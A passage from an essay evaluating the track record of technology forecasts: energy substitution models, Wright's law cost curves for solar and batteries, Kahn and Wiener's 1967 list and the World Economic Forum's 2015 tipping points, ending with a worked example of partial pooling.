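Data from individual firms are more useful here. Basu cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, who found that investment in computers raised a firm's productivity five or more years later. They attribute this to complementary investment that firms' accounts do not record, such as training. Brynjolfsson and others later developed this idea into the productivity J-curve. The finding supports David's view that firms need time to adapt. But this lag was measured on computers themselves, and it is much shorter than the roughly four decades between Edison's first power stations and the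 factory boom of the 1920s. The economy as a whole will take longer than a single firm because firms don't all adopt at once. A forecaster can estimate that part of the delay from figures on how many firms have adopted.

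## Energy forecasts from whole-system substitution and from single cost curves

Energy forecasters have several precedents, unlike the economists who compared computers with the electric motor and had only one, because coal, oil and gas have all spread around the world since 1860, when the usable statistics start. Some forecasters treat the fuels as one system in which each replaces the last at a steady pace. Others extrapolate the cost of a single technology, such as the solar panel.

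### One fuel after another

Cesare Marchetti, who tried to date the next surge of basic innovations, also helped to produce the best-known system forecast. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, treat wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear energy as technologies competing for one market. If only two technologies compete, the newcomer's market share f usually follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, or a straight line on this scale:

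log(f / (1 − f)) = at + b

Here a is the speed of the takeover and b sets its date.

With three or more fuels, the lines can't all stay straight, because the shares must add up to 100%. The model therefore lets one fuel at a time bend:

1. Fit a straight line to the past share of each fuel that is clearly growing or declining.
2. Find the oldest fuel that is still growing and give it whatever share the others leave over. As newer fuels grow, its share levels off and starts to fall.
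3. Once its path on the way down is almost straight, put it on a straight line of its own and repeat the second step with the next-oldest fuel.

These rules have the odd consequence that new energy sources don't affect a fuel already in decline, so in the model extra nuclear power displaces mostly gas and no coal.

A new fuel took about 100 years to go from 1% of the world market to 50%. At that pace it has only 9% after 50 years. A later version of the chart, Marchetti and Nakicenovic's *World Primary Energy Substitution* (1996), labels coal with 1920, oil with 1970 and gas with 2030. These are apparently the years when each fuel peaks, which would put the peaks 50 or 60 years apart. In 1979 the model implied a fairly rapid end for coal, a large role for gas, and a negligible one for solar, geothermal and fusion energy over the next 50 years.

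Marchetti and Nakicenovic had good reason to be confident in their method, which fitted nearly all of the roughly 300 cases they tried well. When they fitted the world curves only to data from 1900 to 1920 and extended them to 1970, the largest error they reported was about seven percentage points, for gas, despite a depression and a world war in between. They wrote that the system seemed to have "a schedule, a will, and a clock". As in any hindcast, though, they already knew the later data when they chose the model's rules.

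### The forecast shares and the actual ones

*Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compares the model's shares for about 2000 with the actual ones. The table adds shares for 2025 from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The nuclear forecast for 2025 continues the model's line from 1% in the early 1970s through 6% in 2000. The other forecasts for 2025 give only the direction each fuel was heading.

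| | Model, 2000 | Actual, 2000 | Model, 2025 | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | 25% | Under 10% | 27.7% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | Under 25% | 33.5% |
| Gas | 52% | 25% | Over 52% | 25.1% |
| Nuclear | 6% | About 6% | About 24% | 5.2% |

The 2026 review counts hydro, wind and solar power by the electricity they produce. Older editions counted the fuel a power plant would have burned to make the same electricity. Using the old method would lower the 2025 shares of coal, oil and gas by about two percentage points each, which is far too little to make the forecast accurate.

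A forecast of no change from 1979 would have been much more accurate than the model. In 1979 oil supplied roughly 46% of the world's commercial energy, coal 27% and gas 19%. Relative to a forecast that those shares would stay the same, the model's skill score for the three fuels in 2000 is about −8.

The nuclear figure for 2000 was about right, but it didn't come from the model. Nuclear power was still too small to fit a reliable line, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose a cautious number after looking at the reactors that countries were building or planning in 1977. Those plans added up to at least 430 gigawatts by 1990. The world had about 320 gigawatts in 1990 and still had less than 430 in 2025. The line they drew through their figure for 2000 was badly wrong after that year.

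Some of the national forecasts were further off. The curves for West Germany showed oil virtually disappearing by 2000, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic wondered what cars would run on. In 2025 oil supplied 42% of reunited Germany's energy. They also thought nuclear power was spreading slightly more slowly in France than in West Germany. France now gets 47% of its energy from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. That difference is hard to explain without politics, which the model treats as a passing disturbance.

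### Smil's criticism and three replies

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil argued in 2000 that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the system. According to Devezas and colleagues, Smil thought many forces had reshaped it after 1973 and that fuel shares had since become largely stable. He pointed to the return of coal, the trouble in the nuclear industry, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's surprising gains in efficiency.

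Oil statistics count against Marchetti and Nakicenovic's argument that the price rises after 1973 were not enough to change the rates of substitution. According to the Energy Institute, world oil consumption had been growing by 7.8% a year before 1973. It grew by only 2.2% a year from then until 1979, then fell, and took ten years to recover.

In a preface quoted in Resilience's *Energy at any cost?*, Smil rejected the idea of a rapid takeover by wind and solar. He too expected the more important shift of the coming decades to be from coal and oil to gas. He has been right so far about the slow pace. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025* reports that fossil fuels' share of world energy fell from 91% in 1986 to 86.2% in 2025. But gas has not led the change. From 2016 to 2025, renewables including hydro added about as much to world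 energy supply as gas did, and in 2025 they added more.

Supporters of the model first replied that the fuels would soon return to their predicted lines. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, recalls that Marchetti's former institute was still publishing the model unchanged in 2002.

Devezas and colleagues' second reply was to count efficiency as a competing fuel. If oil supplies 45% of energy and the economy produces 1.5 times as much per unit of energy as in a base year, they divide 45% by 1.5, count oil as 30%, and credit the other 15% to efficiency. The flat lines then slope again. But they would slope whenever efficiency rose, even if the mix of fuels never changed, so the new fit is weak evidence of which fuel replaces which. The extended curves also relied on an official projection that efficiency would improve by about 2% a year. Over the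 past decade, world output grew by 2.7% a year and energy supply by 1.4%, so efficiency improved by about 1.3% a year.

Modis, a long-standing user of the method, made the third reply. He concedes that the original picture is "unquestionably no longer valid" and fits a new one to data from 1965 to 2020. Coal and oil don't follow straight lines separately, so he combines them, reasoning that both pollute heavily. Devezas and colleagues had combined oil with gas because companies extract and transport them in similar ways. Both reasons are sensible, but a forecaster who is free to regroup the fuels can usually find some grouping that produces straight lines.

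The new version at least includes a forecast that we can check. The last column below shows the 2026 review's figures converted to the older counting method that Modis used.

| | Modis's forecast for 2025 | No change from 2020 | 2025, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Gas | 26% | 25% | 23% |
| Nuclear | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Hydro | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Other renewables | 10% | 6% | 10% |

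Modis forecast renewables correctly, where a no-change forecast would have been wrong, but he expected coal and oil to lose ground faster than they did. He also expected solar to overtake wind after 2024, and it did so in 2025. He gave a 90% chance that total energy use would be between about 602 and 631 exajoules, but by his way of counting it was about 645. Five years is a short test, though, and the original model also looked good over short periods.

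### The fifth upswing

Grübler and Nowotny (1990), in *Towards the Fifth Kondratiev Upswing*, combined this work on energy with long-wave theory. They thought the world was in a turbulent transition between two phases of growth. The old phase had relied on mass-produced goods that took a lot of steel and oil. They expected the next to rely on lighter products whose value lay more in information. Natural gas would suit this phase well, they thought, because it was clean, plentiful and easy to use on a small scale.

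They also thought it "rather likely" that energy prices would stay fairly low, after inflation, for about 20 years. Oil prices stayed low for more than half that time, then climbed steeply. By 2008 the average price was about as high, after inflation, as in the record year of 1980, and in 2010 it was still about twice the 1990 level.

The forecast failed partly because Grübler and Nowotny expected that poorer countries would not repeat the steel-heavy growth of the post-war decades. They noted that world steel output had been stuck at 700 to 800 million tonnes a year. It has since risen to more than 1.8 billion tonnes, mostly because of China. They were right that output would not grow sevenfold again, as it had since the Second World War, but the increase still took enormous amounts of energy. Coal, not gas, was the largest source of new energy supply from 1996 to 2005, according to the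 Energy Institute's figures.

Gas production has roughly doubled since the late 1980s, but gas's share of world energy has risen by only a few percentage points. Grübler and Nowotny's more specific judgement about gas turbines was more accurate. Manufacturers were guaranteeing efficiencies above 50% at the time, and Grübler and Nowotny said 60% looked technically feasible. The best gas power plants passed 60% in the 2010s. They gave no growth rate for the upswing that could be checked. World output has grown by 2.7% a year over the past decade, compared with nearly 5% in the post-war boom.

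Their list of leading technologies came from Robert Pry, who had helped devise the two-technology version of the substitution model. Its entries for 1985 to 2050 are gas, nuclear power, information, telecommunications, and communication by satellite and laser. The communication technologies were good choices, though safe ones by 1990. Nuclear power was a poor choice, since its share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% to 8.8%. The list omits solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. It places artificial intelligence and biotechnology among the emerging technologies that would dominate the next cycle, after 2050, which looks much too late for AI.

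### Wright's law

A forecaster can also ignore the energy system and study what one product costs. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general version, Wright's law, holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output:

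c = c₀ (Q / Q₀)^(−α)

Here Q is cumulative output, c₀ is the cost when cumulative output was Q₀, and α sets how quickly cost falls as Q grows. If cost falls 20% each time Q doubles, α is about 0.32, and ten doublings reduce cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original level.

Ten doublings also multiply cumulative output by 1,024, so how soon the product gets cheaper depends on how fast output grows. Cost falls by about 8% a year if cumulative output grows by 30% a year, but by only 3% if it grows by 10%.

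Under a simpler rule, a generalisation of Moore's law for computer chips, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. This rule gives the same forecast as Wright's law when output grows at a steady rate. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the two on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate.

The difference matters more to a government that wants to make something cheaper by buying a lot of it. Lower costs also increase sales, so a neat curve doesn't prove that production lowers costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War, when the army ordered what it needed more or less regardless of price. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing production and half to improvements that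 came with time anyway.

### How far ahead a cost trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They used the yearly rule and treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock carries over into later years, so if a shortage makes panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

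A forecaster estimates μ from the last m years and extends it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error is

K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from a slight error in the estimated trend, whose effect is small at first but eventually exceeds that of the shocks. The table below is for a technology whose cost has fallen by about 10% a year for ten years, with typical shocks of 15%.

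| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of today's cost | Range with a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 77–106% |
| 5 | 61% | 40–91% |
| 10 | 37% | 19–72% |
| 20 | 14% | 4–43% |

After 20 years, the highest cost in the forecast range is ten times the lowest. But almost the whole range is well below today's cost, which may be enough to know for planning a power grid.

Farmer and Lafond tested this with thousands of hindcasts on 53 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, using only a few years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the theory implied. They were larger than the simple formula predicts because years of fast improvement tend to follow one another, so the model needed one more parameter to account for this correlation.

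However, the hindcasts probably overstate the method's reliability a little. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement. Someone forecasting in 1970 couldn't have known which ones to drop. The results therefore show how reliable a falling cost trend is only for technologies that did keep improving.

### Solar panels and batteries

The main alternatives to cost curves have been expert surveys and large computer models of the economy and the energy system. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 of these models' projections of how fast the cost of building solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, and none was close to the actual rate.

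| | Yearly fall in cost | Cost left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Fastest projection | Just under 6% | About 54% |
| Outcome | 15% | 20% |

Panel prices had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980. Applying that rate to the whole solar installation would have predicted that 35% of the cost would remain after ten years. That prediction is still too high, but it is much closer to the actual cost than any of the 2,905 projections.

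Experts also forecast energy costs poorly. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took surveys in which experts had given ranges for the future costs of six energy technologies. They then made their own forecasts with Wright's law and with the yearly rule, using the data available at the time of each survey, and compared all the forecasts with costs in 2019. The ranges from the cost curves contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer. Nearly all the forecasts from both experts and cost curves were too pessimistic.

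Solar panel prices have kept falling faster than the trend. Farmer and Lafond's forecast, which used data up to 2013, had prices continuing to fall by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that they would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. At that rate, panels in 2025 would have cost about 30% of the 2013 price. Chinese factories were selling them for about 10 US cents a watt in 2025, compared with around 70 cents in 2013, or roughly a tenth of the earlier price after inflation. Part of the difference arose because Chinese manufacturers had built far too many factories and were losing money, so the price exaggerates the fall in cost.

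Battery prices, by contrast, fell more slowly than forecast. The research company BloombergNEF reported in 2020 that the average lithium-ion battery pack cost $137 per kilowatt-hour, 89% less than in 2010, and it expected $101 by 2023. The price in 2023 was $139, because lithium and other metals had become more expensive. It fell to $108 in 2025, or about $87 in 2020 money. Extending the central trend line of the 2010s would have given about $45, which is too low by a factor of nearly two after five years. That error is large but not astonishing by Farmer and Lafond's formula.

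### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Experience has not always lowered the cost of nuclear power. France had the best conditions for lowering costs in the 1970s and 1980s, with one state-owned utility building dozens of reactors to a few standard designs. But *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up* (Grübler, 2010) estimated that the cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first reactors and the last. Later figures from France's national audit office showed a much smaller increase. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea.

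A common explanation is that factories make solar panels and batteries by the million, so a better process lowers costs immediately, while a reactor is a large construction project on its own site, and regulators may change the rules partway through. In Meng and colleagues' cost forecasts for 2030, those based on cost curves were lower than the experts' for technologies made in small, repeated units and higher for the others.

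Way and colleagues note that the prices of coal, oil and gas have swung widely but haven't shown a clear long-run fall over more than a century either. Drilling and mining have improved enormously, but companies have had to move to deposits that are harder to reach.

Assuming that a technology's costs will fall 20% per doubling because solar panel costs did can mislead a forecaster. Using each technology's own record avoids this problem, since a record of rising nuclear costs gives a forecast of rising costs. A review of long-range energy forecasts, summarised in Berkeley Lab's *Energy forecasting*, warns, "Do not assume fixed laws of human behavior", and learning rates deserve the same caution.

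### From cost to adoption

Even a perfect cost forecast doesn't show how much people will buy, and Wright's law can't predict that amount because it needs future output as an input. Way and colleagues use scenarios instead. In the fastest one, solar, wind, batteries and equipment for making hydrogen keep growing at about their recent rates for a decade, and the energy system becomes cheaper than one that continues to run on fossil fuels. This scenario estimates what a transition would cost but doesn't predict that one will happen.

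Official forecasts of adoption have been poor. According to CleanTechnica's *US EIA Projected the Future of Electricity Generation in 2001* (2022), the US Energy Information Administration expected wind and solar to meet 0.5% of American electricity demand in 2020. They supplied about 11%. The agency also misjudged coal, which it had tracked for decades. According to Skeptical Science, in 2008 it expected coal power to grow, just as the decline began, and it did not forecast a long-term decline until 2023.

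Solar adoption in Pakistan depended heavily on things other than the price of panels, which were cheap everywhere. In 2021 the country got 3% of its electricity from solar. Then the price of imported gas rose sharply, the grid remained expensive and unreliable, and the government charged no tax on imported panels. By 2025 the share was 22%, including rooftop panels. In India, by contrast, a shortage of transmission lines held solar back. Even a perfect forecast of panel prices made in 2021 would have given no reason to expect such a jump in Pakistan in particular.

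World solar generation grew by 30% in 2025, and grid battery capacity grew by 66%, to 16 times its 2020 level. Solar still supplied only about 1.7% of the world's total energy, or nearly 4% by the older counting method, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic's claim that it would play a negligible role for 50 years has held up better than their forecasts for coal and gas. But solar's share of total energy grew by about 28% in 2025, whereas a small share grows by less than 5% a year at their standard rate.

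They did warn that new energy sources often spread quickly at first, with outside money, and then slow down at 2 or 3% of the market. Solar has about that share of total energy, so it may be too early to rule out a slowdown. In electricity, however, solar passed 3% around 2020 and had reached 8.7% by 2025 without slowing down.

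## Two lists of dated forecasts, from 1967 and 2015

The forecasts of fuels and solar panels all concern one industry, but two well-known lists covered many technologies and gave a date for each. Two American futurists drew up the first in 1967, and the second came from a 2015 survey by the World Economic Forum. People later presented the 2015 list as a single technological revolution, so it offers a way to check whether knowing that a technology belongs to such a group helps predict what happens to it.

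### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book based on five years of the institute's work. It lists a hundred innovations that they considered "very likely" before the century ended.

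Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in a range of sciences to judge the list. Each rated every forecast on a five-point scale: 1 for "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that came true), 2 for "Okay" (a good one that came true), 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for "Oops" and 5 for "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, which also lists the forecasts with the best and worst ratings:

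| Best ratings | Worst ratings |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, from local to worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Lasers for measuring, cutting, communication and other uses | Human hibernation for hours or days |

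In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) adds other failed forecasts, pointing out that nobody mines the oceans or lives in undersea colonies. Automated grocery stores were technically feasible by then, but people didn't want them.

Albright's pass mark left little margin for forecasts that were correct but unexciting. If seven judges rated a forecast "Okay" and one rated it "Not Yet", it averaged 2.125 and failed. If five said "Bingo" and three said "Not Yet", it averaged 1.75 and passed, although more judges thought it hadn't happened. The judges also differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and they disagreed most about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. All of them knew how the century had turned out, which makes it easy to read a vague forecast as describing something that exists.

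The overall figure doesn't seem to depend much on who does the judging, though. The futurist Andy Hines, who had worked with Albright, graded the hundred forecasts himself and found that 49% had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25% were close. Counting the near misses would put the success rate at about three-quarters.

Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than either result justified. They wrote that one could find a responsible person who would call each innovation highly likely before 2000, and that they themselves would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. His best argument is that the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds of at most five to one,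 or a probability of 83%, so anything on the main list should have been likelier than that.

If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 came true, their mean squared error was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45. Giving every innovation a 50% chance would have produced an error of 0.25, so their skill score relative to that baseline is −0.8. They said the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read "very likely" as anything other than a prediction.

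A 50% guess is a crude baseline. A better one would be what other experts in 1967 thought of the same hundred innovations, but nobody asked them. The closest substitute is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which checked predictions Americans made in those years and found that less than half had come true or were on their way. Kahn and Wiener's hit rate was therefore about normal for such forecasts, as far as lists with different contents can be compared. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies less well than the technologies themselves, and that experts on a subject did no better than anyone else.

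### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in the other eight fields. The Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) lists those eight as transport and infrastructure, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle.

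The gap is probably too large to be luck. If 15 of the hundred forecasts were about computers and communication, then 12 of them (80%) were right, compared with 33 of the other 85 (39%). A random 15 would include at least 12 of the 45 successes about once in 300 tries. Such a result could have appeared in any of Albright's nine fields, so the chance of seeing it in at least one is closer to 3%.

His explanation is that the technologies underlying computers and communication were already getting better and cheaper in 1967, and continued to do so. Falling costs also let more people experiment and contribute improvements, which keeps the trend going. He advises forecasters to look for similar sustained trends.

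Kay's reading of the same book makes that advice harder to follow. He argues that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, and that the Hudson Institute did this. Airliners, for example, had become faster for decades, but today's are no faster than the jets of 1967. Electronics was the one large area where such a projection would have been too low. Several fields had sustained trends, so a forecaster who looked for them would have made the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones.

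Albright could reply that he means trends in cost as well as performance, and that only computing had the loop in which cheaper technology attracts more innovators. The hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues on 62 technologies give this some support, since past costs helped predict later ones. But Albright came up with his explanation after he knew which field had done best. Testing it would require identifying the fields with such a loop in advance.

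Even so, his result is decent evidence for a much narrower kind of group than a wave or a revolution: innovations that share an input whose price is falling. A forecaster can check beforehand whether an innovation belongs by asking whether cheaper circuits would make it easier, a test that clearly includes business computers and excludes hibernation. But forecasts that depend on one trend tend to succeed or fail together. If progress in chips had stalled in 1975, most of the computing forecasts would have failed, so their success is closer to one good result than to a dozen.

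### The World Economic Forum's 21 tipping points

In March 2015 a council of the World Economic Forum began asking executives and experts in information and communications technology when 21 "tipping points" would occur. The choices ran from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", plus "never". The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports the 816 responses.

The council's subject was software, and the preface quotes its vice-chair, Erik Brynjolfsson, on a "second machine age". Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, supplied the better-known label, arguing that a fourth industrial revolution was following those of steam, electricity and computing. In a release, the software industry group BSA (2016), whose president had chaired the council, linked the survey to the theme of that January's Davos meeting, "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". Schwab then reused the 21 tipping points in a book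 on the subject and added two (Morris, *The 21 (plus two) "deep shifts" driving the fourth industrial revolution*). The dates therefore came from people in the industry, before anyone linked them to the theory of a revolution.

The Forum gave an average date for each tipping point but left out everyone who answered "never". This matters most for the first AI joining a company's board of directors, which 30.5% of respondents thought would never happen. The others gave an average date of 2026. Counting each "never" as 50 years away would move the average to about 2038, though the Forum mentions this option and rejects it as arbitrary.

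Using the share of respondents who expected each event by 2025 avoids this problem. The 21 shares add up to 16.2, so the average respondent expected about 16 of the events within ten years. The table lists the 20 events whose average expected date was 2026 or earlier. The other event, 10% of world GDP "stored on blockchain technology" (the shared ledgers behind bitcoin), had an average date of 2027.

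| Tipping point | Average date | Expected it by 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 2018 | 91% | Missed |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 2021 | 86% | Unscored |
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 2022 | 91% | Unscored |
| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | 2022 | 89% | Unscored |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 2022 | 84% | Unscored |
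| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 2023 | 86% | Unscored |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 2023 | 84% | Missed, on the usual meaning |
| First government replaces its census with big data | 2023 | 83% | Unscored |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 2023 | 82% | Unscored |
| 90% of the population use smartphones | 2023 | 81% | Missed |
| First tax collected through a blockchain | 2023 | 73% | Unscored |
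| 90% of the population have regular internet access | 2024 | 79% | Missed |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 2024 | 76% | Unscored |
| Over half of home internet traffic is for appliances and devices | 2024 | 70% | Unscored |
| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 2025 | 81% | Unscored |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 2025 | 75% | Unscored |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars, worldwide | 2025 | 67% | Unscored |
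| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 2026 | 78% | Missed |
| First city of over 50,000 people without traffic lights | 2026 | 64% | Unscored |
| First AI on a corporate board | 2026 | 45% | Unscored |

All five of the scored forecasts failed, although the average respondent expected about four of them to come true by 2025. These five are not a fair sample of the 21 tipping points, because each sets a threshold for mass use, whereas eight of the 21 need only a first case, which is easier to achieve and harder to judge. In 2014, for instance, a Hong Kong investment firm called Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had given an algorithm a seat on its board. If that counts as an AI director, the event happened a year before the survey. By 2011 a San Francisco hospital had robots preparing patients' medicines, but people could disagree about whether they were pharmacists. Some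 of the unscored forecasts clearly failed, such as the one that car sharing would overtake the private car, but adding only the obvious failures would bias the score.

### Internet users and driverless cars

Four of the five forecasts that failed did so because too few people are online. According to *Year in review 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), 5.8 billion people used the internet in 2024 and 2.3 billion did not, so 72% were online rather than the expected 90%. The share had reached 76% by 2026 (ITU, 2026). People who are offline can't use free online storage, so that forecast, due in 2018, still has not come true. Most offline people also lack a digital presence, which the Forum described as a person's interactions and traces on online platforms.

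GSMA (2026), a report from the mobile operators' trade association, counts 4.8 billion people, about 59% of the world, who use mobile internet on their own device. Others may own a smartphone without going online, but ITU estimates that only 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, so smartphone ownership can't have reached 90%.

A simple baseline would have done much better on internet access. The Forum put internet use at 43% in 2015, and ITU's figure for 2010 was about 29%. Here is what those two numbers imply:

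| | Internet use in 2024 | Year it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 90% | 2024 |
| Straight line | 68% | About 2032 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 70% | About 2035 |
| Outcome | 72% | Not by 2026 |

The smartphone forecast also conflicted with a market forecast, on the same page of the Forum's report, of 3.5 billion subscribers by 2019, or about 45% of the world's population. Reaching 90% by 2023 would have meant doubling the number of users in four years, after the people easiest to sell to already had phones.

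Some of this depends on whether "the population" means the world's or a single country's. The Forum named Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as closest to having 90% of adults on smartphones, which suggests that a single country could reach the tipping point. By that standard the internet forecast would be true, since 93% of people in high-income countries were online in 2026. But several countries had already met that standard in 2015, so it would hardly have been a forecast.

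The forecast for driverless cars missed by far more. Waymo, the American market leader, had roughly 4,000 of them in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Americans own around 280 million cars and light trucks, so 10% would be 28 million, or 7,000 times Waymo's fleet. Other companies' robotaxis are too few to make up the difference. Waymo reportedly wants to quintuple its fleet in 14 months. If it could keep up that pace, it would reach 28 million in 2033.

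Respondents could have seen in 2015 that the date was implausible, even if they expected the technology to work perfectly. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and keep them for many years. For driverless cars to make up 10% of cars on the road in 2026, they would have needed about a fifth of all new sales from 2018 onwards. Only 1% of respondents said that driverless cars would never reach 10%, the lowest share of "never" answers for any item, and the rest may still be right that it will happen eventually.

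### Results within the supposed revolution

All five scored forecasts failed, and grouping the technologies under the fourth industrial revolution gave little idea of how badly each would fail. By the year the forecast fell due, internet use had covered about three-fifths of the distance from its 2015 level to 90%, while driverless cars had covered almost none of the distance to 10%. One would expect differences that large from unrelated technologies. However, four of the five results depend on internet use, so this compares only two cases, and the internet started with billions of users while driverless cars started with a few test vehicles.

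Progress in one technology in such a group can even hinder the spread of another, as AI has done with smartphones. The Forum expected cheaper computing to put a supercomputer in nearly everyone's pocket. But GSMA reports that demand from AI data centres has made memory chips scarce. By early 2026 memory prices had more than doubled in six months, and they rose another 80–90% in the next three. Cheap smartphones have become much more expensive as a result, and GSMA expects poor countries to suffer most. Even before most of that increase, an entry-level handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income.

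The 2015 results also weaken the case for Albright's narrower group. Most of the Forum's list is about computing and communication, the field in which Kahn and Wiener were right 80% of the time. Storage had the kind of trend he recommends, since the price of disk space had been falling roughly tenfold every five years, but cheaper disks didn't help people who had no internet connection.

I would not conclude that computing became less predictable after 1967, because the two lists ask for different things.

 

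Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had 33 years to come true, and most required a technology to exist and find some use. The Forum's respondents gave dates three to 12 years away, and many of their forecasts required most of humanity, or a large share of a market, to adopt a technology.

Swapping the wording of the two lists shows how much it matters. The forecast of cheap, high-capacity communication was among the best-rated of 1967. If Kahn and Wiener had said that 90% of people would have it by 2000, they would have been badly wrong, because only about 7% of the world used the internet that year. If the Forum had asked when driverless taxis would carry paying passengers in an American city, an answer of 2026 would have been safely right. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are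 Piling Up*). Falling costs seem to be a better guide to whether a technology will work and find a market than to when nearly everyone will have it.

A broad theory can also distract forecasters from such details. Luu's *Futurist predictions* reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that those who applied a few big ideas to every subject, while knowing little about each, generally did badly even when the ideas were right. In 2015, forecasters who believed that software would change the world were right, but they could not infer from this how long Americans keep their cars.

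A proper test of the fourth industrial revolution would have required asking the same 816 people in 2015 about a control list of technologies outside the supposed revolution, matched for how widely people already used them and how far they had to spread. Solar power would have been a good candidate. It was not among the 21 tipping points, yet its share of the world's electricity nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025. A forecaster who used the Forum's list to decide which technologies would spread fastest would have overlooked it. Solar is one example picked with hindsight, so it can't show that technologies left off the list generally did better.

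## Borrowing information from related technologies

Forecasters can learn from other technologies even if they doubt that there was a fourth industrial revolution. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method for doing this, estimates one technology's future from a weighted mix of its own data and the record of similar technologies.

Suppose that a new technology has been growing by 40% a year, but its record is so short that this estimate has a standard error (the typical error from having limited data) of 20 percentage points. Similar technologies have grown by 20% a year on average, with a spread of 10 points among them. The technology's own record then gets the weight

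w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the spread among the similar technologies and s is the standard error. Here w is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%.

The weight shifts towards the technology's own record as data accumulate. If each year's growth is independent of the last, it takes four times as much data to halve the standard error. The table assumes the technology keeps averaging 40%.

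| Amount of data | Standard error | Weight on own record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 points | 20% | 24% |
| Twice as much | 14 points | 33% | 27% |
| Four times as much | 10 points | 50% | 30% |
| Sixteen times as much | 5 points | 80% | 36% |

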